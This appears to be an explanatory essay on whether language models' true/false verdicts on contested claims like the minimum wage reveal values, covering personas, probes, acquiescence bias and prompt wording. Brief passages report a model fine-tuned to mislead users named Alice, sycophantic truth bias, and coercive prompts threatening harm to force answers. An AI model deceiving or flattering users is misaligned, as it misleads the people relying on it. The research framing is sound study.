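# What language models' truth judgements about contested social claims reveal about their values

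## What is a model being asked when it is asked whether a contested claim is true?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use such programs to check facts, and they can also ask whether a political or moral statement is true, such as "minimum wages destroy jobs" or "a rich country owes its lowest-paid workers a decent income". Such statements are contested social claims, meaning that informed groups disagree about them because they differ on facts, values or both. A model's answer, in words or as a probability, is its truth verdict.

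Language models' verdicts on contested social claims often lean in one political direction. The lean could reflect a model's values, meaning standing tendencies to favour some outcomes or principles over others across many different tasks, not only in answers to a questionnaire. But the model may also have learned facts that happen to support one side. It may be repeating a text pattern, which is a regularity of wording or opinion in its training text that affects nothing else it does. The answer may also come from a role that developers trained into the model, or from the wording of the question. How much we can learn from a verdict depends a good deal on the kind of claim being tested and what "true" means for that kind of claim.

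### From predicted text to an assistant's answer

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting how each document continues. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires more than memory, because continuing a worked multiplication requires a method for multiplying, and continuing a forum argument requires some representation of the people arguing.

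Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. To do this, they use example answers, human preferences or scores from a second model, called a reward model.

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These are the intermediate results between the question and the answer, and researchers can record and alter them.

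A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A probe fitted to plain facts may or may not work on value claims.

Post-training changes the kind of answer a model gives to the same question. A base model given the line "The minimum wage is fair. True or false?" continues as a document containing that line might, with an answer, an argument, or the next item in a quiz. A post-trained model normally continues as the Assistant, its default persona (the character or point of view it writes from). Marks and colleagues compare the underlying network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with characters in a novel. They are unsure how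 complete this account is. Another possibility is that the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. If they are right, "the model's values" means the Assistant's values, and a verdict given under another persona is evidence about a different character.

Some evidence suggests that the default persona is a real feature of the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, asked each role the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations over the answers. Those averages varied most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and leviathans, to professional roles, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. Pushing the activations away from that end (steering) made the models more likely to identify as someone else. A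 base version was available for one of the three models, and running it on the same texts gave nearly identical directions, so post-training seems to pick out a region that was already there. But post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to that region. The persona drifted in conversations with distressed users and in ones that pressed the model about its own workings.

### Four kinds of contested claim

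One policy, the minimum wage, is enough to show how different these claims can be:

- "The US federal minimum wage bought less in 2009 than it did in 1968." This is a settled fact that has become political.
- "A national minimum wage of $15 an hour would leave fewer teenagers in work." This is an open empirical question.
- "Raising the pay of the worst-paid workers matters more than protecting their employers' profits." This is a pure value claim.
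- "The minimum wage is a burden on small businesses." This is a mixed claim, because "burden" both describes and evaluates.

The claim about 1968 can be checked with arithmetic. The federal minimum wage rose from $1.60 an hour to $7.25, about four and a half times as much, while consumer prices rose about sixfold. This fact is more useful to campaigners for a higher minimum than to their opponents, but it is true whichever side it helps. A model that answers "true" shows that it knows the fact, and it could do so while holding any view about what Congress should do. Several errors that all favoured one side would be better evidence of its values, although gaps in the training text could also cause them.

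Researchers can check a model's answers about settled facts against an answer key. For *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a key by collecting 500 true sentences from reference works in ten fields and changing each slightly to make a false version. For example, they changed the origin of QR codes from Japan to the UK. Two of the researchers checked every false sentence, and the team could then mark fifteen models' answers right or wrong. When a user stated a true belief and then asked "do I believe this?", the models confirmed it 92.1% of the time, but they did so only 54.4% of the time when the belief was false. In some cases GPT-4o answered the factual question instead of the one about the user's belief. Newer models may well do better, but a model could also answer the wrong question about a contested claim, for instance by treating "is this value claim true?"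 as "do most people say this?". That mistake would be harder to detect because there is no answer key for value claims.

The claim about teenagers also has an answer, but nobody has established it. Economists who want the same things for teenagers can disagree about it because they trust different studies or expect different effects in rich and poor regions. An unqualified "true" mostly shows how the model resolves mixed evidence, or which side's arguments are more common in its training text. Values might bias the answer, as they do in people who find convenient findings more convincing. To show that, a tester would need an independent estimate of what the evidence supports, but the question is open because there is no agreed estimate. A single verdict on such a claim is therefore poor evidence of a model's values.

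Pure value claims look more promising because facts alone cannot settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out Hume's Law, which holds that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a conclusion about what is good or what anyone ought to do. So if a model gives a firm verdict on whether pay should come before profits, its factual information alone cannot have justified the answer. The answer could reflect a value, but it could equally reflect a text pattern, and the tester has no agreed answer key to mark it against. Twin sentences don't help here, because swapping "pay" and "profits" produces the other side's opinion rather than a known falsehood.

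Claims are also less often purely evaluative than they look. Two people with the same principles can disagree about whether "the minimum wage should be $15" because they expect different job losses. The encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* (2005) reports that some philosophers think much moral disagreement is like this, with people sharing fundamental principles but differing over non-moral facts. A tester who wants to measure values needs claims whose answers don't depend on facts such as how many jobs would be lost.

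Mixed claims are the hardest to interpret. Philosophers call words such as "selfish", "cruel" and "rude" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate, whereas thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" do little describing. "Burden" behaves like a thick term, since it means an unwelcome cost. "Fair" is nearer the thin end, but it still has something to do with how people share things. If a model answers "false" to the claim about small businesses, the answer could mean that their wage bills don't go up, or it could equally mean that they do go up and the owners ought to pay.

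Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that accepting a factual description can sometimes commit a person to an evaluation. Anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, for example, must also accept that it is rude. The usual reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, is that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd, because they reject the sexual morality that comes with the word. Foot's defenders can answer that a prune is still a prune even if somebody will only call it a "dried plum". By the same reasoning, a union organiser who agrees with a café owner about every line of the payroll but won't say "burden" may be objecting to the word and not to the truth of a sentence that uses it. A one-word verdict from a model doesn't show which of these is being rejected.

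The obvious remedy, splitting the sentence into a claim about costs and a claim about whether those costs are bad, may lose some of the original meaning. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the evaluative point of a word could not learn to apply it to the same cases as the people who use it. If so, the descriptive half can't simply be separated from the evaluative half. The split probably loses little for "burden", but it is hard to see what the descriptive half of "fair" would be.

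### What "true" adds to a claim

On the face of it, "Is it true that pay matters more than profits?" is a request for a fact-check. Deflationism about truth gives a reason to hear it differently. On this view the word "true" adds nothing of substance to a statement, and to call a statement true is just to assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) puts the core idea in an equivalence schema:

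⟨*p*⟩ is true if, and only if, *p*.

Substituting "snow is white" for *p* gives the result that "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The encyclopedia entry *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* quotes W. V. Quine's version, "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." Deflationists think the word "true" is useful because it lets a speaker endorse claims without listing them, as in "Everything Smith says is true". But they deny that true statements share some underlying nature. For example, Venezuela's political history explains why Caracas is its capital, the physics of the solar system explains why the earth goes round the sun, and the two explanations have nothing in common.

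Under the schema, the value claim "Pay matters more than profits" is true if, and only if, pay matters more than profits. Anyone who sincerely calls it true therefore endorses it, just as if they had asserted it outright, even if the question was phrased as a quiz item. This doesn't depend on deflationism. Rival theories, such as the view that truth is correspondence to the facts, also accept the schema and only deny that it is a complete account of truth. Sincerity matters more than the choice of theory. An actor who calls something true on stage endorses nothing, and if Marks and colleagues are right about personas, any endorsement in a model's verdict belongs to the Assistant character.

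Similarly, "*p*" is false if, and only if, not-*p*, so calling a claim false endorses its denial. Answering "neither" leads to a contradiction. If a value claim *p* is not true, then not-*p* follows from the schema for "true". If it is not false either, then not-not-*p* follows from the schema for "false". One way to avoid this is to keep the deflationary account of "true" but restrict which sentences can be true or false, and exclude value claims as unfit to be either. When a tested model answers "neither" or refuses to choose, the response is hard to interpret because it may reflect ignorance, a trained habit of avoiding politics, or a philosophical position about value claims.

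### Three readings of the same verdict

Suppose a model answers "true" to the claim about pay and profits. A moral realist, as the encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* uses the term, holds that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. For a realist, the model's answer is right or wrong in the same way as its answer about 1968, even though people disagree about which it is. A realist therefore cannot treat a lean in a model's value judgements as proof of bias, because the moral facts might lean the same way. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts but think that none of them is true, so they would count the model's answer as a mistake whatever produced it.

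Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes for or against things. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains the idea with the difference between saying that one dislikes something and booing it. Testers can run into the same difference when they word their questions. If they ask "Do you favour higher pay over profits?", they are requesting the model's report about itself, which could be inaccurate. On the expressivist view, "Is it true that pay matters more?" is instead an invitation to express the attitude directly. Expressivists can keep the word "true" by borrowing the deflationary account. According to the current version of *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, they hold that a speaker should call a moral judgement true only if he or she accepts it. But if truth requires so little, it is harder to say what expressivists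 are denying when they deny that moral claims describe facts.

For a relativist, a model's verdict on a moral claim is incomplete unless it specifies whose standard applies. The encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "Polygamy is morally wrong", which may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but is neither true nor false "simply speaking". The relevant standard is usually that of the people making the judgement, though some relativists use that of the people being judged. It is often easy to tell which society's standards a human speaker is using, but not which ones apply to a model that learned from the text of many societies and that one company then post-trained. A relativist would have to ask whose standard the model's answer follows, and could treat the answer itself as evidence.

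All three readings take a sincere "true" as acceptance of the claim, but a model could imitate acceptance by reproducing patterns in text. Hare described something similar in people. Amoralists, who call things wrong but are not at all moved to avoid them, may be using the word in an "inverted commas" sense, alluding to other people's value judgements without making one. Whenever a model says "true", it could likewise be alluding to other people's judgements.

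Shang Lu (2026) goes further in *Meta-ethics and AI*, arguing that current language models do not reason morally at all. In Shang Lu's view, they produce apparent moral judgements by predicting the next word, cannot derive for themselves the principles they should follow, and reflect the ethics of their designers. The warning about designers is fair, since post-training does aim at particular answers, but the point about prediction is weaker. Marks and colleagues' multiplication example shows that predicting text can require working something out. Shang Lu's own criteria for an AI with its own ethics also concern what a system can do, regardless of the underlying process. By those criteria, the fact that a model predicts words cannot settle whether its verdicts express values, so we also have to consider its behaviour on other tasks.

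## What would count as encoding a value rather than repeating text?

If somebody says that low-paid workers deserve more, and then tips well and votes for a higher minimum wage, both their words and their conduct are evidence of what they value. With a language model, we can also examine its activations. Philosophers disagree about how much this internal evidence matters. Some look for an internal state that functions as a belief or a value, while others think that having one is just a matter of showing the right pattern of behaviour.

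### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They do this partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An economist can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, and see which bet they take. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

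*Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right on topics where the model ought to know the answer. It should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. The reasoning is that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that is usually wrong can't do that.

*Coherence* means that the representation is logically consistent and doesn't change with the phrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The representation should also cover combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

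*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. If a probe separates true from false statements comparing numbers but fails on statements about where cities are, it has not found a general representation of truth.

*Use* means that the model draws on the representation when it produces output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

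No single condition is enough to show that a model encodes a value. True sentences that a tester can check tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or matching what most Westerners believe, and a probe may have picked up one of those instead of truth. Some probes have scored well on accuracy but failed on sentences containing "not".

### What changes when the target is a value

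Accuracy can't be used as a criterion where there is no agreed answer to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein already exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" from accuracy tests for this reason, and it also rules out pure value claims, such as the one about pay and profits. Coherence, uniformity and use still apply, but they need adjusting because values play a different role from beliefs.

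Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, in which wanting something means tending to do whatever would achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. Conduct so understood depends on both beliefs and desires. A model that advises a café owner against a pay rise might give little weight to the staff's welfare, or it might give it a lot of weight but predict that the rise would close the café.

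A coherent value should produce the same judgements when claims are reworded, and its rankings should be consistent. For example, a model that puts pay above profits, and profits above low prices, should put pay above low prices. But a model can answer "false" to both "pay matters more than profits" and "profits matter more than pay" without contradicting itself, because the two might matter equally.

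A model can also be coherent without considering the question. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, includes a reference model that ignores its input and bases its output only on the number of possible answers. It scores 89.4 for coherence, but its accuracy is no better than chance. Accuracy scores reveal this problem on factual questions. Value claims have no accuracy score, so a model that answered "it depends" to everything could look very consistent.

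Uniformity would mean that the same preference for the worst-off appears across questions about rents, sick pay, bank charges and the minimum wage. But a representation of what a left-leaning newspaper columnist would write could also pass both the coherence and uniformity tests, because columnists cover all these topics and hold fairly consistent views. A base model needs some representation of that kind to predict newspaper text. For value claims, it is the equivalent of "what most Westerners believe".

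The main test is therefore whether the model uses the candidate representation in other tasks. A representation of the columnist's opinions could easily lead the model to answer "true" without affecting how it draws up a shift rota, divides a training budget or summarises a report on pay. If changing the candidate representation changes the rota and the budget as well as the verdict, then it is guiding other behaviour, which a mere text pattern does not do.

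Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the four conditions can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Acceptances influence what people do, occur across subjects and have to be reasonably consistent, so they can meet the conditions too. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake.

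Behaviour can also resemble a value without reflecting one. An employers' federation press officer can follow the official line in every statement and memo, yet privately vote for a higher minimum wage. A model trained to follow a company's guidelines might be in the same position. Testing for this requires changing the model's conditions, and Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and fixed instructions, the prompt, the tools available and the conversation so far. Persistence across these changes seems to be the best available substitute for accuracy, although it doesn't provide a check against the world as accuracy does.

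One inconsistent verdict is weak evidence that a model lacks a value, though inconsistency across many tasks would be strong evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark, and this doesn't show that they don't know the story.

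### Does a value need anything inside?

Interpretationists doubt that the internal search is necessary. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In an early passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Dennett calls doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs misplaced, because he claims only that ascribing beliefs to it explains and predicts its moves. He goes further in a later remark, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

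On this view, a model values the pay of the worst-paid if we can predict its rotas, budgets and summaries better by assuming that it does than by making other assumptions. The value doesn't have to correspond to a direction in the model's activations. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) borrows Dennett's example that people believe the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to each such belief. Likewise, a waiter may already oppose a tax on tips without ever having considered one.

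*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers cases in which models make up new names for new things, and argues that beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than implementation details do. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, even without being convinced of it, should then become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

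A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes values too easily. David Chalmers partly avoids this objection by using the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chat models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions, could then have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Interpretationists can answer that the rule "it turns statements into questions" predicts ELIZA's behaviour better than any desire does. The same comparison can be made for a language model if somebody states the simpler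 rule and tests it.

Ned Block's objection is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would be faultless, but most people still feel that it has no mind. No real computer could store such a table, but a smaller version of the problem affects every questionnaire, because a model could have learned a stock answer to each of forty familiar political statements. Interpretationists would have to rely on tasks that have no stock answer.

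Friedman and Duede point out that probes may find the researcher's concepts instead of the model's. When researchers probed a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, they got very different results depending on whether they classified squares by colour or by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede also borrow an argument from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A researcher who finds a "fairness direction" without having seen the model do anything fair has much the same problem.

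Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious problem for ascribing beliefs and desires to models, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation contains a separate agent with its own desires, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. This might justify ascribing desires, but a preference that lasts for one chat is not a standing tendency, so it is not a value in the sense that matters here. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied output. The model would then have something like a value, but its verdict on the minimum wage would mostly be evidence of what it thinks the user wants.

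Much current measurement falls between the two camps. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with people using international survey data and defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" reflected in its subjective judgements across contexts. This approach is behavioural, but the behaviour it measures consists of judgements, and a stable text pattern would also produce stable judgements. The interpretationist case is much more convincing when it includes how a model acts as well as what it judges.

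If values are stable tendencies that show up across many tasks, then interpretationists are right that a model could have a value without any single internal representation of it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require such a representation. Internal evidence is still useful, because two models that behave alike on every task tried so far may do so for different reasons, and those reasons affect how they will behave on new tasks.

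### Where a disposition came from and how it works now

How a model acquired a disposition doesn't settle how that disposition works now, though people often dismiss a model's verdict because the model only learned it from text. A nurse may have picked up her views on pay largely by imitating her parents, and she may still vote based on them.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe the mistake as inferring how a system does something from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, representing who gains and loses from a policy could help a model predict text about policies.

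Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five is two. At first the model memorised the answers, scoring 100% on the sums it had trained on and poorly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and further training then removed the memorised answers. The data and the training goal were the same throughout, so knowing that the model had learned from examples would not show whether it had memorised the answers or learned the general method.

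Grzankowski and colleagues argue that training can explain away a mental state only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation from training is better. "It was trained to predict text" usually meets neither requirement. It is compatible with both shallow phrase matching and a general ability, so it doesn't predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar task. A more specific explanation, that the model matches phrases, predicts that performance will fall when the phrases change. An explanation based on text patterns is therefore a useful rival to one based on values only if it is a hypothesis about how the model works now.

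The origin of a behaviour does matter in some cases. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, notes that nobody supposes an animal learned to behave as if in pain by imitating creatures in pain, whereas language models learned their behaviour by imitating people. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that imitation plausibly explains a model's reports of conscious experience completely. "I care deeply about fairness" looks similar, since many people say so in the training text and the sentence is easy to repeat. Imitation explains less completely why a model would favour the lowest-paid in fifty differently designed budgets.

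Training a disposition into a model deliberately also doesn't make it a value. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The model is probably just producing a trained response, with no wish to mislead Alice. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

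A tester can check whether a model holds a value by changing the facts so that its usual answer no longer serves that value. Suppose a model always supports higher minimum wages. The tester could describe a town where an increase would close the only factory and leave its lowest-paid workers without an income. A model that cares about those workers should change its advice, while one that is only repeating a familiar position will probably still recommend the increase.

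### Five explanations of one verdict

Suppose a model answers "true" to the claim that raising the pay of the worst-paid matters more than protecting profits. There are at least five possible reasons:

- **A value.** The model favours the worst-paid across many tasks, and the verdict is one more example.
- **A belief about facts.** It has learned, say, that low pay makes people ill and that profits soon recover, and it answers on that basis.
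- **A text pattern.** Agreement usually follows sentences like this one in the training text.
- **A persona or trained answering policy.** The Assistant is a character who sides with the underdog, or post-training rewarded a particular kind of answer to political questions.
- **An artefact of the test.** The model tends to agree with statements whatever they say, which psychologists call acquiescence, or it tends to pick the first option.

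A verdict may have several of these causes at once. The persona explanation also overlaps with the first, because a persona might have values of its own. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that the characters people talk to really have beliefs and desires, because attributing them is essential for predicting the conversation efficiently. In the paper's view, the user and the model create the character together, much as players do in *Dungeons and Dragons*. If so, a questionnaire partly creates the character whose values it measures, and a value found in one kind of conversation may be missing from another.

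The table gives what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | Rewording | Change of persona | New tasks | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Same side, even when agreeing means answering "false" | Persists if the network has the value; may change if only the Assistant does | Choices favour the same side, though nobody asks for an opinion | Verdicts and choices move together, on several topics |
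| Belief about facts | Same answer while the meaning stays the same | Persists unless the new character believes different facts | Affects choices only where those facts matter | Altering the fact moves only the answers that depend on it |
| Text pattern | Holds for familiar phrasing and weakens for unfamiliar phrasing | Follows whatever such characters usually write | Little or no effect | The verdict moves and unrelated choices don't |
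| Persona or answering policy | Holds while the question is recognisably political | Changes, often sharply | A persona carries over; a narrow policy does not | Moving away from the Assistant changes many unrelated answers too |
| Artefact of the test | Changes with the order of options or the direction of the statement | Mostly persists if the format stays the same | Disappears with the format | Agreement moves whatever the statement says |

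Testers can often expose artefacts by rewording a claim, and text patterns by setting a new task. Values and factual beliefs are harder to separate because both can survive rewording and guide choices, so a tester also has to change the facts, as in the factory example. Steering gives stronger evidence when small pushes produce specific changes, because a strong enough push can change a model's output even along a direction the model doesn't normally use.

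### How much one verdict weighs

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a model would agree with the claim about pay with probability 0.9 if it had the value, and 0.8 if it were only reproducing a text pattern. Then the ratio is

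0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

A tester who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the value a probability of about 53%. A "false" would have been more informative, since its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which would lower the probability to 33%. Repeating the question hardly helps. Ten agreements would raise the odds to about 3.2 to 1 if they were independent, but a model that gave a stock answer the first time will probably give it again.

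The other explanations make a "true" answer even weaker evidence of a value. Suppose all five explanations start at 20%, and the probability that the model agrees with the claim is 0.7 given a factual belief, 0.85 given a persona or answering policy, and 0.5 given an artefact. One "true" answer then raises the probability of the value explanation from 20% to 24%.

Evidence from a different task can be much stronger. Suppose the model has to divide a budget, and the probability that it favours the lowest-paid is 0.7 if it encodes the value and 0.2 if it only repeats a text pattern. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so seeing the model favour them raises the probability that it encodes the value from 50% to 78%. The 0.2 may be too low, because training text about budgets may lean the same way as text about wages. If the true figure is 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.17, and the budget choice is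 hardly better evidence than the verdict on wages.

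## Does the verdict survive a change in how the question is put?

If a model's answer about pay and profits reflects a value, it shouldn't change when the question begins "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion", or when "agree" is the last option instead of the first. Researchers have tested this mainly with questionnaires written for people. Single answers often change with the wording. The overall political direction of many answers is much steadier, but that steadiness could have several causes.

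### Sixty-two statements and no neutral option

The standard method is to show a model a list of statements, record how far it agrees with each, and add up the answers. The Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire, is often used for this. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

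In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier articles that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of those articles used prompts that pressed the model to choose an option. When Röttger and colleagues removed this pressure, all ten models they tried, which are now old, often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% of the statements. In 95 of the 100 non-answers the team read, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

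The team also tried more forceful prompts, up to saying that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. The two GPT-3.5 models usually complied, the two GPT-4 models hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned losing a job. A reluctant model may still lean to one side, because post-training may have taught it to stay out of politics. But if a model takes a side only under threat, a tester learns little from that about what it would tell an ordinary user.

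Much smaller changes mattered too. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question and left the statements alone. When they asked Mistral for its "perspective", it scored −3.6 on the economic scale, where negative means left, and −5.2 on the social scale, where negative means libertarian. When they asked how it "perceives" the same statements, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. For both models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, the gap between the two most distant results was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

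Finally, the team asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when it had to choose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same with 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. A change in the models' politics would probably have produced at least a few such moves, so a simpler explanation is that the models were readier to agree when choosing an option and readier to object when writing freely, whatever the statement said.

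### Separating endorsement from acquiescence

A tester can measure acquiescence by presenting each claim together with its negation. Suppose a model sees "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should not rise" many times each, and agrees with the claim 80% of the time and with the negation 50% of the time. Let *e* be the model's endorsement of the claim and *a* its acquiescence, both measured from an even split. Endorsement raises agreement with the claim and lowers agreement with the negation, while acquiescence raises both:

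agreement with the claim = 0.5 + *e* + *a* = 0.8

agreement with the negation = 0.5 − *e* + *a* = 0.5

Half the difference between the two rates gives the endorsement, and half their sum, less 0.5, gives the acquiescence:

*e* = (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.15

*a* = (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.15

Suppose a model agrees with a claim 80% of the time and with its negation 50% of the time. A tester who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model leans towards the claim by 30 points from an even split, but half of that would come from a habit of agreeing. A model that agreed with the claim 65% of the time and with the negation 35% of the time would endorse the claim just as much, without that habit. A model that agreed with both 80% of the time would favour neither.

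*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this half-difference and half-sum to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models. It used a 300-item personality inventory in which some items describe a trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. For anxious temperament, the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so models that agreed more with "I worry" items also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool" items. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

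Some models were biased towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general tendency to please the user is an unlikely explanation. Ten commercial models were less biased on average than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, models' answers were consistent when all the items pointed the same way, with reliability scores of 0.85 to 0.96 that psychologists would normally find reassuring. When half the items pointed the other way, the consistency fell to about zero. The same happened with choices between gambles, where a model might simply favour option B.

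None of these tests was political, and the percentages measure how models differ from one another, so they would not show a lean that every model shared. Röttger and colleagues do mention one political check, in which an earlier team gave GPT-3.5 a negated version of the Political Compass. The model still scored as left and libertarian but much closer to the centre, so acquiescence probably explains some of its apparent lean, but not all of it.

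The opposite of a value claim is often not its negation. A model that ranked pay and profits equally might agree with "pay matters more than profits" only 10% of the time, and with "profits matter more than pay" just as rarely. The formula would correctly give it an endorsement of zero, but would also give it an acquiescence of −0.4, wrongly suggesting that it tends to disagree with any claim. The tester should instead pair the original claim with "pay does not matter more than profits", even though that wording is clumsier.

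Truth verdicts have a similar problem, called truth bias, which is a tendency to call statements true whether or not they are. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* reports 4,800 judgements by eight models about whether statements were truthful. Models trained to reason at length before answering had less truth bias than other models, but more than people. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on truthful statements and badly on deceptive ones, a pattern the paper treats as a sign of sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers could detect this because they knew which statements were deceptive. With a value claim, they would have only the model's verdict of "true", and would need to ask about the claim's negation as well to know how much to discount that verdict.

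### When the layout matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the size of these effects with real differences of opinion. They gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also had answers to these questions from people in 15 countries. Each question had a four-point scale, and they varied whether the options ran upwards or downwards and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. Neither change affects the meaning of the question.

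All five models changed their answers significantly. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, 0.114. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a shift of 0.114 is like moving one option along on about a third of the questions. This threshold is low in one respect, because each country's figure averages over many people and averages tend to resemble each other. But a claim that a model's opinions are closer to Germany's than to Nigeria's relies on differences of about this size.

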